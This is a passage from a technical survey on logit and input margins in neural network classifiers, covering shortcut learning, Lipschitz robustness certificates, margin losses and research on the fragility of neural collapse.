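| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| Damped loss | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Stitched loss | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| Log penalty | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
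| Squared penalty | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

Every margin-control loss beat cross-entropy on every dataset. The advantage over the two-stage methods is clear only without group labels, which is the more realistic setting because people often don't know the shortcut in advance. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and some vary a lot. For example, the standard deviation for cross-entropy on CelebA was 9.4 points.

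Results with cross-entropy itself offer some support for the explanation. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of models trained with cross-entropy varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay. The best run used large values of both and stopped at epoch 13, before the groups' margins had time to grow apart. At that point, the loss was about 0.4 both in the groups where the shortcut worked and in those where it failed.

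These experiments depart from the theorem in two ways. First, the networks have far more weights than there are training examples, so many solutions could give equal margins, and some might use the shortcut. Second, in each of the three datasets, more than 75% of examples belong to one class, so forcing equal margins on every example could lead a network to fit the common class and neglect the other. Puli and colleagues therefore used separate settings for each class, aiming for equal margins within a class but allowing different margins between classes.

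### When should margins differ?

Equal margins make sense when a feature determines the label of every example. If the label is uncertain, the logits should reflect the uncertainty. For an input that belongs to the first of two classes 70% of the time, cross-entropy is lowest when that class's logit exceeds the other by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. At 99%, the best margin is 4.6. A common margin of 3 would imply a probability of 95% for both inputs. Some CivilComments labels are ambiguous, as Puli and colleagues acknowledge, so their assumption of a perfect stable feature may fail there.

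A shortcut also adds useful information when the stable feature is imperfect. Suppose the stable feature agrees with the label 80% of the time and the shortcut 90%, with independent errors and equally common classes. The log-odds add up, giving a lead of 3.6 to the class both features indicate when they agree, and 0.8 to the class the shortcut indicates when they disagree. These unequal margins are correct as long as both features keep the same relationship with the label. Ignoring the shortcut would help only if its relationship with the label changed after training.

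Penalties reduce the leads but still leave some room for such differences. With the squared penalty at $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at a lead of about 0.45 for the 70% input and 1.18 for one with a certain label. Results on CelebA suggest that some label error is tolerable too. Puli and colleagues found many photographs of blond people labelled "non-blond", but margin control still improved accuracy on the worst group.

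## When does a large logit margin guarantee robustness?

A large logit margin guarantees robustness only together with a limit on how fast the logits can change with the input, such as a Lipschitz constant. A loss with a built-in margin changes the logits of the training examples, but a perturbed input has different logits. If the network's Lipschitz constant is known, one forward pass is enough to show that no perturbation below a certain size can change the prediction.

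### The certificate

Suppose the logits have Lipschitz constant $L$, measured with Euclidean distances:

$$\lVert z(x+\delta) - z(x)\rVert \le L\lVert\delta\rVert$$

Let $i$ be the predicted class, $j$ any rival and $\Delta$ the change in the logit vector. The gap $z_i - z_j$ then changes by $\Delta_i - \Delta_j$. For a given length of $\Delta$, the gap shrinks most when the whole change falls on these two logits, with $z_i$ dropping by $\lVert\Delta\rVert/\sqrt2$ and $z_j$ rising by the same amount. The gap therefore shrinks by at most $\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$, which is at most $\sqrt2\,L\lVert\delta\rVert$. Every gap starts at the predicted margin $\hat m$ or more, so the prediction cannot change as long as

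$$\lVert\delta\rVert < \frac{\hat m}{L\sqrt2}$$

With a margin of 3 and $L = 1$, this certified radius is about 2.12. The smallest logit change that closes the gap lowers the top logit by 1.5 and raises the rival's by 1.5, which has length $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 1.5^2}$, or about 2.12. Because $L = 1$, the input must move at least as far. A second network with a margin of 30 and $L = 100$ has a certified radius of about 0.21, a tenth of the first network's, even though its margin is ten times larger.

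*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026), a review of networks built around this certificate, compares two real networks on one CIFAR-10 image. A ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of length about 0.07 was enough to erase it. A 1-Lipschitz network (one with $L \le 1$) had a certified radius of about 0.24, although its margin, by the formula above, was only about 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's.

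The certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable, so a confident but wrong prediction is certified too. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$. The true accuracy under worst-case perturbations is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under any particular attack.

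The certified radius can be much smaller than the input margin. One reason is that $L$ has to cover the steepest change anywhere, even if the network is nearly flat around the input. Another is that computing the smallest valid $L$ is intractable for most networks, so practitioners multiply the constants of the individual layers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that this product is always a valid bound, but it can be much larger than the true constant. Suppose one linear layer stretches the first coordinate by 10 and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100. With a margin of 3, the certified radius would then be 0.021 instead of 2.12.

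Some of this loss is avoidable at the last layer, where the distance from a feature to each boundary can be computed exactly. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) proves that if a decision is stable within a distance $r$ in feature space, and the feature extractor has Lipschitz constant $L_h$, the decision is stable within $r/L_h$ in input space. Dividing the feature-space margin by $L_h$ therefore also gives a certified radius. If two weight vectors of length 1 are 60° apart, their difference also has length 1, so the factor of $\sqrt2$ disappears for that pair of classes.

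### Identical logits, different input margins

Measurements on unperturbed inputs cannot replace the Lipschitz constant. *CÆNL* (Alqithami, 2026) proves this with a family of networks small enough to check by hand.

The inputs are points $(u, v)$ in a square with sides of length 1. Class 1 has examples at (0.25, 0.4) and (0.25, 0.6), and class 2 has examples at (0.75, 0.4) and (0.75, 0.6). The logits are $a$ and $-a$, where $a$ is a feature that depends only on $u$, so the network predicts class 1 wherever $a$ is positive. In the plain version,

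$$a(u) = c\,(2 - 4u), \qquad c = \sqrt{24/25} \approx 0.98$$

This falls in a straight line from $c$ on the class 1 examples to $-c$ on the class 2 examples. It crosses zero at $u = 0.5$, so every example is 0.25 from the boundary.

The other version has two narrow spikes, which a few ReLU units can build. The first is a triangle of height $2c$, subtracted from $a$. It starts at $u = 0.25$, peaks at $0.25 + \eta$ and returns to zero at $0.25 + 2\eta$. The second is the same triangle, added to $a$ starting at $u = 0.75$. Each spike is zero at its starting point, so the outputs on the four examples don't change. Both networks have the same features, a margin of 1.96 on every example, a cross-entropy of 0.13 and perfect accuracy. But at $u = 0.25 + \eta$ the spike lowers $a$ to $-c(1 + 4\eta)$, and the network predicts class 2. Similarly, at $u = 0.75 + \eta$ it predicts class 1.

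With $\eta = 0.001$, the boundary is about 0.0005 from every example, and a smaller $\eta$ brings it closer. So no calculation based only on the clean features and logits can guarantee a positive input margin. But the two networks have different Lipschitz constants, about 5.5 without the spikes and about 2,800 with them. Putting these into the certificate gives 0.25 and 0.0005, which equal the true input margins in this example.

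The proof shows that such networks exist, but Alqithami does not claim that training produces such networks. The spikes need weights that grow as $\eta$ shrinks. Ordinary training often produces small input margins too, but for other reasons.

### Building networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1

Because the Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply, a network has a constant of at most 1 if every layer does. ReLU already meets this condition. A linear layer's constant is its largest singular value, so the simplest way to meet it is to divide the weight matrix by that value. A layer that scales one coordinate by 10 and the other by 0.1 then has factors of 1 and 0.01. This almost erases the second coordinate, and after a few such layers the logits hardly respond to some differences between inputs. Most designs therefore use orthogonal matrices, whose singular values are all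 1, so they preserve the length of every vector.

Brau and colleagues group the methods by where the constraint enters:

- A penalty on $\lVert W^\top W - I\rVert^2$ in the loss pulls each weight matrix $W$ towards orthogonality. It may not get all the way there, so the constant can end up slightly above 1.
- A parameterisation computes each weight matrix from free parameters with a formula that always gives a valid result. Gradient descent then adjusts the free parameters as usual.
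- A manifold optimiser starts from orthogonal matrices and takes only steps that keep them orthogonal.

BRONet, which Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, relies mainly on a parameterisation. It turns a free matrix $V$ with more rows than columns into

$$W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

The product after the 2 projects a vector onto the space spanned by the columns of $V$. Subtracting the projection twice reverses that part of the vector and leaves the rest unchanged, so $W$ is a reflection and preserves lengths. For example, if $V$ is the single column (1, 1), $W$ sends (3, 1) to (−1, −3). For convolutions, Lai and colleagues apply the formula after a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency. They also replace ReLU, which discards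 negative values, with MaxMin, which only reorders each pair of values to put the larger first.

Attention layers, the core of transformers, are harder to constrain. They multiply the input by weights that depend on the input, so no fixed constant bounds how fast the output can change. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Randomised smoothing gets around the architecture altogether. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote. If the top class has probability $p_A$ under this noise and the runner-up has $p_B$, the vote is stable within

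$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Psi^{-1}(p_A) - \Psi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Psi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64. This is again a margin divided by a sensitivity, because averaging over noise makes each transformed score change by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of input. The method works for any base classifier, but it needs many forward passes per input, and since the probabilities are estimates, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

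### Why a 1-Lipschitz network still needs a margin loss

Capping the Lipschitz constant $L$ makes the certified radius easy to compute, but training has to make that radius large. For example, a network that gives equal logits to all classes on every input has a Lipschitz constant of 0 but no margin. With $L = 1$, the three radii that researchers usually report for CIFAR-10 (36/255, 72/255 and 108/255) require margins of about 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60. One option is to train with a hinge loss, $\max(0, \sqrt2 L\varepsilon - m)$, where $m$ is the true margin. This loss is zero once the network has certified the example at radius $\varepsilon$.

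In a 1-Lipschitz network, two inputs from different classes cannot both have large margins if they are close together. Suppose they are a distance $D$ apart and have margins $m$ and $m'$. Along the line between them, the gap between the two classes' logits must fall from at least $m$ to at most $-m'$. It can fall by at most $\sqrt2 D$, so $m + m' \le \sqrt2 D$. If the inputs are 0.5 apart, their margins can average at most about 0.35. An unconstrained network could give both inputs a margin of 30 if its logits changed steeply enough between them.

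Lai and colleagues make a more general argument about capacity, using a ramp loss that is 1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a margin above a target $\tau$, and linear in between. A standard result in learning theory implies that the average ramp loss on the training set cannot be far below the error rate on new data unless the family of networks is flexible enough to fit random labels well. A small $L$ limits this flexibility, but their bound on it is $L/\tau$ times the average length of an input, and a uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image already has length 28 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. With $L = \tau = 1$, the theorem's lower bound on the loss is therefore negative, so it holds for any network. Their measurements are better evidence. In the 1-Lipschitz networks whose margins they plotted, no training example had a margin above 2.0, even when they rewarded large margins more strongly.

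Certificate regularisation, an earlier method, rewards a positive margin $m$ by subtracting $\gamma\max(m, 0)$ from cross-entropy. This term has no effect on misclassified examples, but its gradient with respect to $m$ jumps to a constant magnitude of $\gamma$ once the margin becomes positive. If capacity is limited, some of the reward is wasted on examples that already have ample margins.

### The logit annealing loss

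Lai and colleagues' alternative first subtracts an offset $\xi$ from the correct logit, divides all the logits by a temperature $T$ and applies the softmax. If $p_y$ is the resulting probability of the correct class, the loss is

$$\ell = -T\,(1 - p_y)^\beta \log p_y$$

The offset works like CosFace's. The factor $(1-p_y)^\beta$ anneals the loss, shrinking it toward zero on examples that have reached a good margin. BRONet uses $T = 0.75$, $\xi = 2$ and $\beta = 5$.

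The table shows the effect for two classes, the simplest case. It gives the rate at which the loss falls as the margin grows, which measures how strongly an example influences the network's training.

| True margin | Pull without annealing ($\beta = 0$) | Pull with annealing ($\beta = 5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.87 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

Annealing reduces how much an example with a margin of 2 influences training, from about half as much as an example on the boundary to about a twentieth as much. This leaves more of the network's capacity for the other examples.

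The next table gives clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. AOL and LiResNet are earlier 1-Lipschitz designs.

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LiResNet | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet-L without logit annealing | 81.0 | 70.2 | 57.1 | 43.0 |
| BRONet-L with logit annealing | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
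| BRONet with logit annealing and 4 million generated images | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the new loss makes little difference to the large BRONet, and it lowers certified accuracy by half a point at the largest radius. It helps more where capacity is scarcer. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 17.5% to 19.6%. In a smaller ten-layer network on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at that radius rose from 29.2% with plain cross-entropy to 32.6%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Cross-entropy alone therefore produces usable certificates in that network, although Brau and colleagues say that training without regard to margins leads to certificates close to zero.

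The extra training images had a much larger effect than the loss, adding 12 points at the largest radius. Among networks trained without generated data, AOL certifies the most images at a radius of 108/255, but it misclassifies ten more clean images per hundred than BRONet.

These radii are small. A perturbation of length 108/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 2 levels out of 255. BRONet-L's accuracy was 21.0% under attacks that can change each value by up to 8 levels, which allows perturbations four times as long.

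The certificates are also conservative. Lai and colleagues attacked a medium-sized BRONet with AutoAttack at a radius of 108/255, and its accuracy fell to 62.6%, compared with a certified accuracy of 40.4%. The true robust accuracy lies between these figures, and better attacks or tighter bounds might narrow the gap.

Since BRONet, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has scaled these designs to one to two billion parameters on ImageNet. It reports gains of up to 8% in certified accuracy at a radius of 1 over earlier Lipschitz networks, and the best clean and certified accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its manifold optimiser works on weight matrices but not directly on convolutions, so the network instead shifts features to neighbouring positions in the image and mixes them with orthogonal matrices. More data may bring smaller returns, since Brau and colleagues cite a measurement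 on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

### Rounding errors

The certificate assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding errors can invalidate it. Another error can come from computing a layer's largest singular value. A common method approaches this value from below, so stopping early gives an $L$ that is too small and a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach it from above.

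Even with a correct $L$, rounding in the network's own calculations can make a certificate false. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched for false certificates in three small image classifiers, using a certifier that works in exact arithmetic. Murray found them only at radii between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$, and found none among ordinary images at the radii people care about.

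Murray got a different result when he altered the weights of an MNIST network to add a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancel it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this hardly changes the logits, and it leaves the certificate's Lipschitz constants unchanged. But single-precision numbers near a million are spaced 0.0625 apart, so rounding can erase small differences between inputs. Accuracy stayed at 98.3%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. In a similar CIFAR-10 network, 7.9% of the certificates were false. His own certifier adds a bound on the rounding error and requires the margin to exceed that as well.

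### Enlarging the input margin without a certificate

Training can also directly increase an ordinary network's input margins, though the margins are estimated rather than guaranteed. Elsayed and colleagues estimate each margin with their linear approximation, the logit gap divided by the size of its gradient. If a correctly classified example is an estimated distance $d$ from the boundary with a rival class, its penalty is $\max(0, \gamma - d)$, where $\gamma$ is the target distance. A misclassified example has to reach the boundary first, so its penalty is $\gamma + d$. They apply the same loss to distances at several hidden layers and report benefits on a wide range of problems. For a linear classifier, the method is equivalent to a support vector machine.

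The estimate can be far too high or far too low. On Alqithami's examples it is 0.25 with or without the spikes, if the software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to zero, as is usual. DeepFool, the attack used in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), can be wrong in the same way. It repeats the linear approximation from each new point until the prediction changes. In the spiked network, its first step would go straight to the boundary at $u = 0.5$, far beyond the nearest one.

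With a good enough search, though, the nearest boundary point shows how to enlarge the input margin. Call this point $x^*$. The true margin there is zero, and a small change in the weights $\theta$ moves the boundary by the resulting change in that margin divided by its slope:

$$\nabla_\theta\, d_{\text{in}} = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, m(x^*)}{\lVert\nabla_x m(x^*)\rVert}$$

Training should therefore raise the logit margin at $x^*$ rather than at the example. Suppose the margin is $m(x) = 2x - 1$ and the example is at $x = 2$, so the boundary is at $x^* = 0.5$ and the distance is 1.5. Doubling $m$ raises the example's logit margin from 3 to 6 but leaves the boundary at 0.5, because the margin there is still zero. Changing the −1 to −0.8 instead raises the margin at 0.5 by 0.2. Since the slope is 2, the boundary moves by 0.1 to 0.4, and the distance grows to 1.6.

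Ding and colleagues (2018) based max-margin adversarial training (MMA) on this relationship. For each correctly classified example, MMA searches for the shortest perturbation that causes a misclassification, then trains the network to lower the loss at that point. This in effect sets each example's perturbation limit according to its current margin, whereas standard adversarial training uses the same limit for every example. They reported that MMA was effective on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against perturbations measured by Euclidean length and by largest pixel change.

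Moving a boundary away from one example can bring it closer to another. Xu and colleagues (2023) used the formula to track the boundary's speed during adversarial training, and found that the boundary moved away from some vulnerable examples while moving towards others. Their method, dynamics-aware robust training, prioritises the examples with the smallest margins. They reported better robustness than earlier defences on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) at several perturbation sizes. Under this kind of training, logit margins can fail to reflect input margins. Ngnawé and colleagues found unusually weak margin consistency in two networks trained to enlarge input margins.

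Khan and colleagues estimate sensitivity instead of distance. They add random noise to training inputs and penalise the feature extractor whenever the features move more than a chosen multiple of the distance the input moved. This takes much less computation than adversarial training. They combined the penalty with a final stage that assigns each input to the class of the stored prototype nearest its features. On MNIST, this network kept 52.9% accuracy under a standard attack that made networks without the penalty fail almost completely. But random noise tests only a few of the directions an attacker could choose, so the chosen multiple is not a proven Lipschitz constant, and dividing a margin by it does not certify robustness.

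## Why are well-separated classifiers still easy to fool?

Class separation is measured on unperturbed images, so it does not limit how far features move when an image changes slightly. In networks with standard training, experimenters have found that an invisible change to an image can move its features from one cluster to another. Theorists have also shown that, in some simple settings, the network with the larger normalised margin or the tighter clusters can be easier to fool.

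### The case that separation helps

Some evidence links separation to robustness. Papyan and colleagues tracked robustness as their networks' features collapsed. For each of 21 combinations of dataset and architecture, they used DeepFool on 100 test images to estimate the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, as a fraction of the image's norm. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, this fraction rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245. The mean is almost ten times the median, so a few combinations must account for most of the gain, and the typical gain was small.

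A last layer in the simplex arrangement has equal non-zero singular values, so it doesn't amplify feature changes more in one direction than in another. But the earlier layers can still turn a tiny change in the image into a large change in the features.

Lyu and Li found that input margins grow with longer training, which points to the same conclusion. But a network's input margins can double and still be too small to make it hard to fool.

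Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, tried to make classifiers robust by using a loss that encourages features to form tight clusters. They started from a result by Schmidt and colleagues (2018) that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. New images are expensive to collect, but a loss can pack the features of existing images more densely, which might give the network enough examples in each region of feature space.

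Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits, so it does not directly encourage dense packing. With two classes, all the features with a given logit gap have the same loss and form an infinite flat surface parallel to the boundary. Two features can therefore have equally low losses and still be far apart. Pang and colleagues instead fix a centre for each class before training, with the centres as far apart as possible, and penalise the squared distance between each feature and its class's centre, so a feature can have a low loss only if it is close to that centre.

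They reported clearly better robustness than cross-entropy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with similar accuracy on clean images. They had also adapted some of the attacks to their own defence. But in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen published defences, including this one, and circumvented all of them.

### A larger margin with a smaller input distance

A classifier can be easy to fool even when training maximises its margin, because a large normalised margin does not always put the decision boundary far from the data. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) illustrates this with two small networks.

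The training set has $d$ examples in $d$ dimensions. Each example $x_j$ lies on its own axis at a distance of $\sqrt d$ from the origin, and half the examples belong to each class. Both networks have one hidden ReLU unit per example. The output adds up the units for positive examples and subtracts those for negative ones. The networks differ only in what unit $j$ computes:

- Network A uses $\text{ReLU}(2x_j \cdot x/d - 1)$. On its own example, $x_j \cdot x_j = d$, so the unit's value is 1. On every other example the ReLU receives −1, so the value is 0.
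- Network B uses $\text{ReLU}(x_j \cdot x/d)$. The value is again 1 on the unit's own example and 0 on the others, but on the others the ReLU receives exactly 0.

The two networks have the same hidden features and the same margin of 1 on every training example. Network B's weights have a much smaller norm, mainly because it has no biases. If the two layers of each network are scaled to minimise its weight norm, B's normalised margin is $\sqrt{d+4}$ times A's, or about 100 times when $d$ = 10,000.

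In network A, a perturbation shorter than $\sqrt d/2$ changes the input to each ReLU by less than 1. The example's own unit stays active and all the others stay at zero, so the prediction cannot change. With $d$ = 10,000, this holds for any perturbation shorter than 50.

In network B, all the other units are on the verge of becoming active. Moving a positive example a distance $s$, spread equally over the axes of the $d/2$ negative examples, raises each negative unit by only $s\sqrt2/d$. But there are $d/2$ of these units, so the output falls from 1 to $1 - s/\sqrt2$ and becomes negative once $s$ exceeds 1.41, however large $d$ is.

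Two examples in this dataset are about 141 apart when $d$ = 10,000, but Network B changes its prediction after a step about a hundredth of that length.

### How general is the result?

Gradient flow favours solutions with B's weakness under certain conditions. Vardi and colleagues consider two-layer ReLU networks and $m$ training examples, all of length $\sqrt d$, in two classes of comparable size. If $p$ is the largest absolute inner product between two different examples, they require

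$$m \le \frac{d+1}{3(p+1)}$$

At every KKT point of the margin problem, there is provably a single vector $z$ that changes the network's prediction when subtracted from any positive training example or added to any negative one. The length of $z$ is at most of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, even though a network exists that withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. If the number of examples $m$ is proportional to $d$ and inner products are bounded by a constant, the length of $z$ does not grow with $d$.

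The vector $z$ is a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$, where $y_i$ is the label, 1 or −1. At a KKT point, each hidden unit's weights are a combination of training examples. In units that raise the output, positive examples have positive coefficients and negative examples have negative ones. In units that lower the output, the signs are reversed. Subtracting $z$ therefore reduces the input to every unit that raises the output and increases the input to every unit that lowers it. Some of the units that lower the output may be inactive at first, but the proof shows that their inputs are never far below zero. Subtracting part of $z$ brings them to the threshold, and subtracting the rest lowers the output from 1 to −1 or below.

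$z$ depends only on the training data, so the same vector fools every network that gradient flow could reach, whatever its width or initial weights. Vardi and colleagues connect this to the well-known observations that one adversarial perturbation can fool a network on many images and that a perturbation made for one network often fools another.

The condition on $m$ is strict because it requires the examples to be few and nearly at right angles to one another. For random points on a sphere, the theorem covers only about $\sqrt d/\log d$ examples. With $d$ = 10,000 that is about 11, ignoring constants, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions. A corollary applies the condition only to the examples that attain the smallest margin. The rest of the dataset can then be large and clustered, but the guarantee covers only the examples at the margin.

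Experiments suggest that the effect also holds outside the conditions of the proof. Vardi and colleagues drew random points in up to 1,000 dimensions, labelled them at random and trained networks until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$. The number of examples ranged from $d^{0.5}$ to $d^{1.5}$. In every case, a perturbation along $z$ much shorter than $\sqrt d$ changed the prediction on all the examples at the margin, defined as those whose margin was within 10% of the smallest. These examples made up at least 92% of the training set. The results were almost the same for network widths from 100 to 8,000. Because the labels were random, the networks had no pattern to learn that would apply to new examples, so these experiments only cover training examples.

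### When a network averages its features

As Li, Pan and colleagues recount in *Feature Averaging* (2024), Frei and colleagues extended the result to data with a pattern to learn, where inputs come from $k$ clusters with nearly orthogonal centres and each class consists of several clusters. They proved that a two-layer ReLU network trained indefinitely classifies almost all new inputs correctly, but that perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ fool it. A different network could withstand perturbations of order $\sqrt d$.

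Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured what the fragile network looks like, and Li and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture. Their cluster centres $\mu_j$ are exactly orthogonal and have length $\sqrt d$, and each input is a centre plus random noise. Gradient descent then leads to a network close to a multiple of

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j \in J_+} \mu_j \cdot x\Big) - \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j \in J_-} \mu_j \cdot x\Big)$$

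where $J_+$ and $J_-$ are the clusters in the positive and negative classes. The network has learned one average direction per class and cannot tell the clusters within a class apart. Li and colleagues call this feature averaging.

Suppose half the clusters belong to each class and the input is at the centre of a positive cluster. The first sum is $d$ and the second is 0. The perturbation subtracts $\mu_j/k$ for every positive cluster and adds $\mu_j/k$ for every negative one. Each of the $k$ steps changes one of the sums by $d/k$, so the first sum falls to $d/2$ and the second rises to $d/2$. The output is then 0, and any further movement in the same direction changes the prediction. The steps are orthogonal and each has length $\sqrt d/k$, so the total perturbation has length $\sqrt{d/k}$.

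A network with a separate detector for each cluster could use units of the form $\text{ReLU}(\mu_j \cdot x - d/2)$. At a cluster's centre, the input to the ReLU is $d/2$ for that cluster's detector and $-d/2$ for all the others. A perturbation of length $s$ changes each of these inputs by at most $s\sqrt d$, so no perturbation shorter than $\sqrt d/2$ changes the network's prediction.

The table compares the two networks for $d$ = 10,000. It also gives the class separation index $R^2$ for the hidden features, ignoring the noise within clusters, which is small here.

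| Clusters | Averaging: length that fools it | Averaging: $R^2$ | Detectors: length withstood | Detectors: $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 32 | 1 | 50 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 50 | 0.01 |

The averaging network has perfect class separation because every cluster in a class produces the same hidden features. In the detector network, two clusters of the same class are as far apart as two clusters of different classes, so its separation is close to zero when there are many clusters. Yet the detector network is more robust. Collapsing a class to a single point discards the differences between its clusters, which the detectors use.

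The result depends on the cluster centres being orthogonal. Many small steps at right angles combine into a short perturbation, but the averaged unit changes by the sum of their effects. If all the clusters in a class had nearly the same centre, the steps would point the same way and the perturbation would have to be much longer. The number of clusters also matters, since with only four the averaging network is no more fragile than the other network in this example.

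The proof also assumes classes with similar numbers of clusters, very small initial weights, a very small learning rate and fixed output weights. For $k$ clusters, the dimension must be at least of order $k^{10}$, which is ten billion when $k$ is ten, and the number of training examples at least of order $k^7$. Li and colleagues still observed averaging in synthetic data with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions. Their theorem covers a finite number of training steps, so it does not depend on the extremely slow approach to a KKT point.

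### Do finer labels help?

Training a network to predict the cluster, and not just the class, encourages it to keep clusters apart. Li and colleagues prove that with cluster labels, gradient descent aligns each hidden unit with a single cluster centre. Summing the predicted cluster probabilities within each class then gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$, the best possible order.

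The labels alone do not guarantee this outcome. Suppose the score for cluster $j$ is $\text{ReLU}((\mu_j + \sum_l \mu_l) \cdot x)$, where the sum runs over all clusters in the same class. At the centre of cluster $j$, its own score is $2d$, the other clusters in its class score $d$ and the rest score 0. The logit margin is $d$ and the loss is tiny, but every score contains the class average, so perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ fool the network. Gradient descent does not converge to this solution.

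To test the idea on photographs, Li and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They replaced the last layer of a pretrained ResNet-18 with a small two-layer network and trained that network with either the two group labels or the ten original labels. With two labels, each unit's weights correlated about equally with the mean features of all five classes in its group, whereas with ten labels they correlated mainly with those of one class.

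On the two-group CIFAR-10 task and on telling odd from even MNIST digits, ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch with ten labels kept higher accuracy under the same attacks than networks trained with two. The improvement is only relative, because standard CIFAR-10 networks already train with all ten labels, and small perturbations still fool them on every image in some experiments.

### Where do adversarial perturbations move the features?

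These theories concern two-layer networks. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied deeper ones in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. They trained a VGG and a ResNet-18 for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with three runs each. They then perturbed the training images and checked whether the features were still collapsed.

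The CIFAR-10 experiments used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 of the pixel range, and an adversarial perturbation of about the same size that could change each colour value by at most 8/255. Over the 3,072 values of an image, either has a length of up to about 1.74, which is 6% of the length of a mid-grey image.

The collapse measurements were almost the same on noisy images as on clean ones. The adversarial perturbations, however, reduced accuracy to zero. When Su and colleagues grouped the perturbed images by their correct class, the features were no longer concentrated and the class means no longer formed a simplex.

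When Su and colleagues instead grouped the same images by predicted class, the mean feature of each group pointed in almost the same direction as the clean mean of the wrongly predicted class. The perturbations had therefore moved features from one cluster to the neighbourhood of another, which they call cluster leaping. The attack only raises the loss for the correct class, so features could have stopped just across the boundary or moved to an empty region instead.

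Grouping by predicted class produces groups of unequal size, which distorts the collapse measurements. Su and colleagues therefore ran a second attack that pushed every image of class 1 towards class 2, class 2 towards class 3 and so on, with the last class pushed towards the first. It succeeded on every image. The means of the perturbed features were separated by equal angles, as in a simplex, and lined up with the clean means of the target classes. But their lengths were unequal, and the features were more scattered around them than in the clean clusters.

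When ten class means form a simplex, any two are about 1.49 times as far from each other as each is from the global mean. An image change of about 6% can therefore move the features by more than the distance between a class mean and the global mean. The clusters are far apart in feature space, but the features change so quickly with the input that a small change to the image can move them from one cluster to another.

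### Where in the network does the change grow?

Su and colleagues repeated their measurements at each layer. In networks with standard training, the features of clean images become steadily more clustered with depth. The features of perturbed images are about as clustered as those of clean ones in the early layers, but they don't form tight clusters in the later layers. The small difference between a clean image and its perturbed copy therefore grows through the network.

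For each layer, Su and colleagues averaged each class's features over the clean training images, then assigned every perturbed image to the class with the nearest average. On CIFAR-10, this classifier was about 40% accurate on both perturbed training and test images when it used an early layer, while the full network misclassified all the perturbed training images.

But the attack targeted the full network, not the early-layer classifier. A perturbation designed to fool the early-layer classifier could lower its accuracy much further, so the 40% figure doesn't measure its robustness. The experiment does show that the early layers still contain information about the correct class that the later layers lose.

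### What adversarial training does to margins

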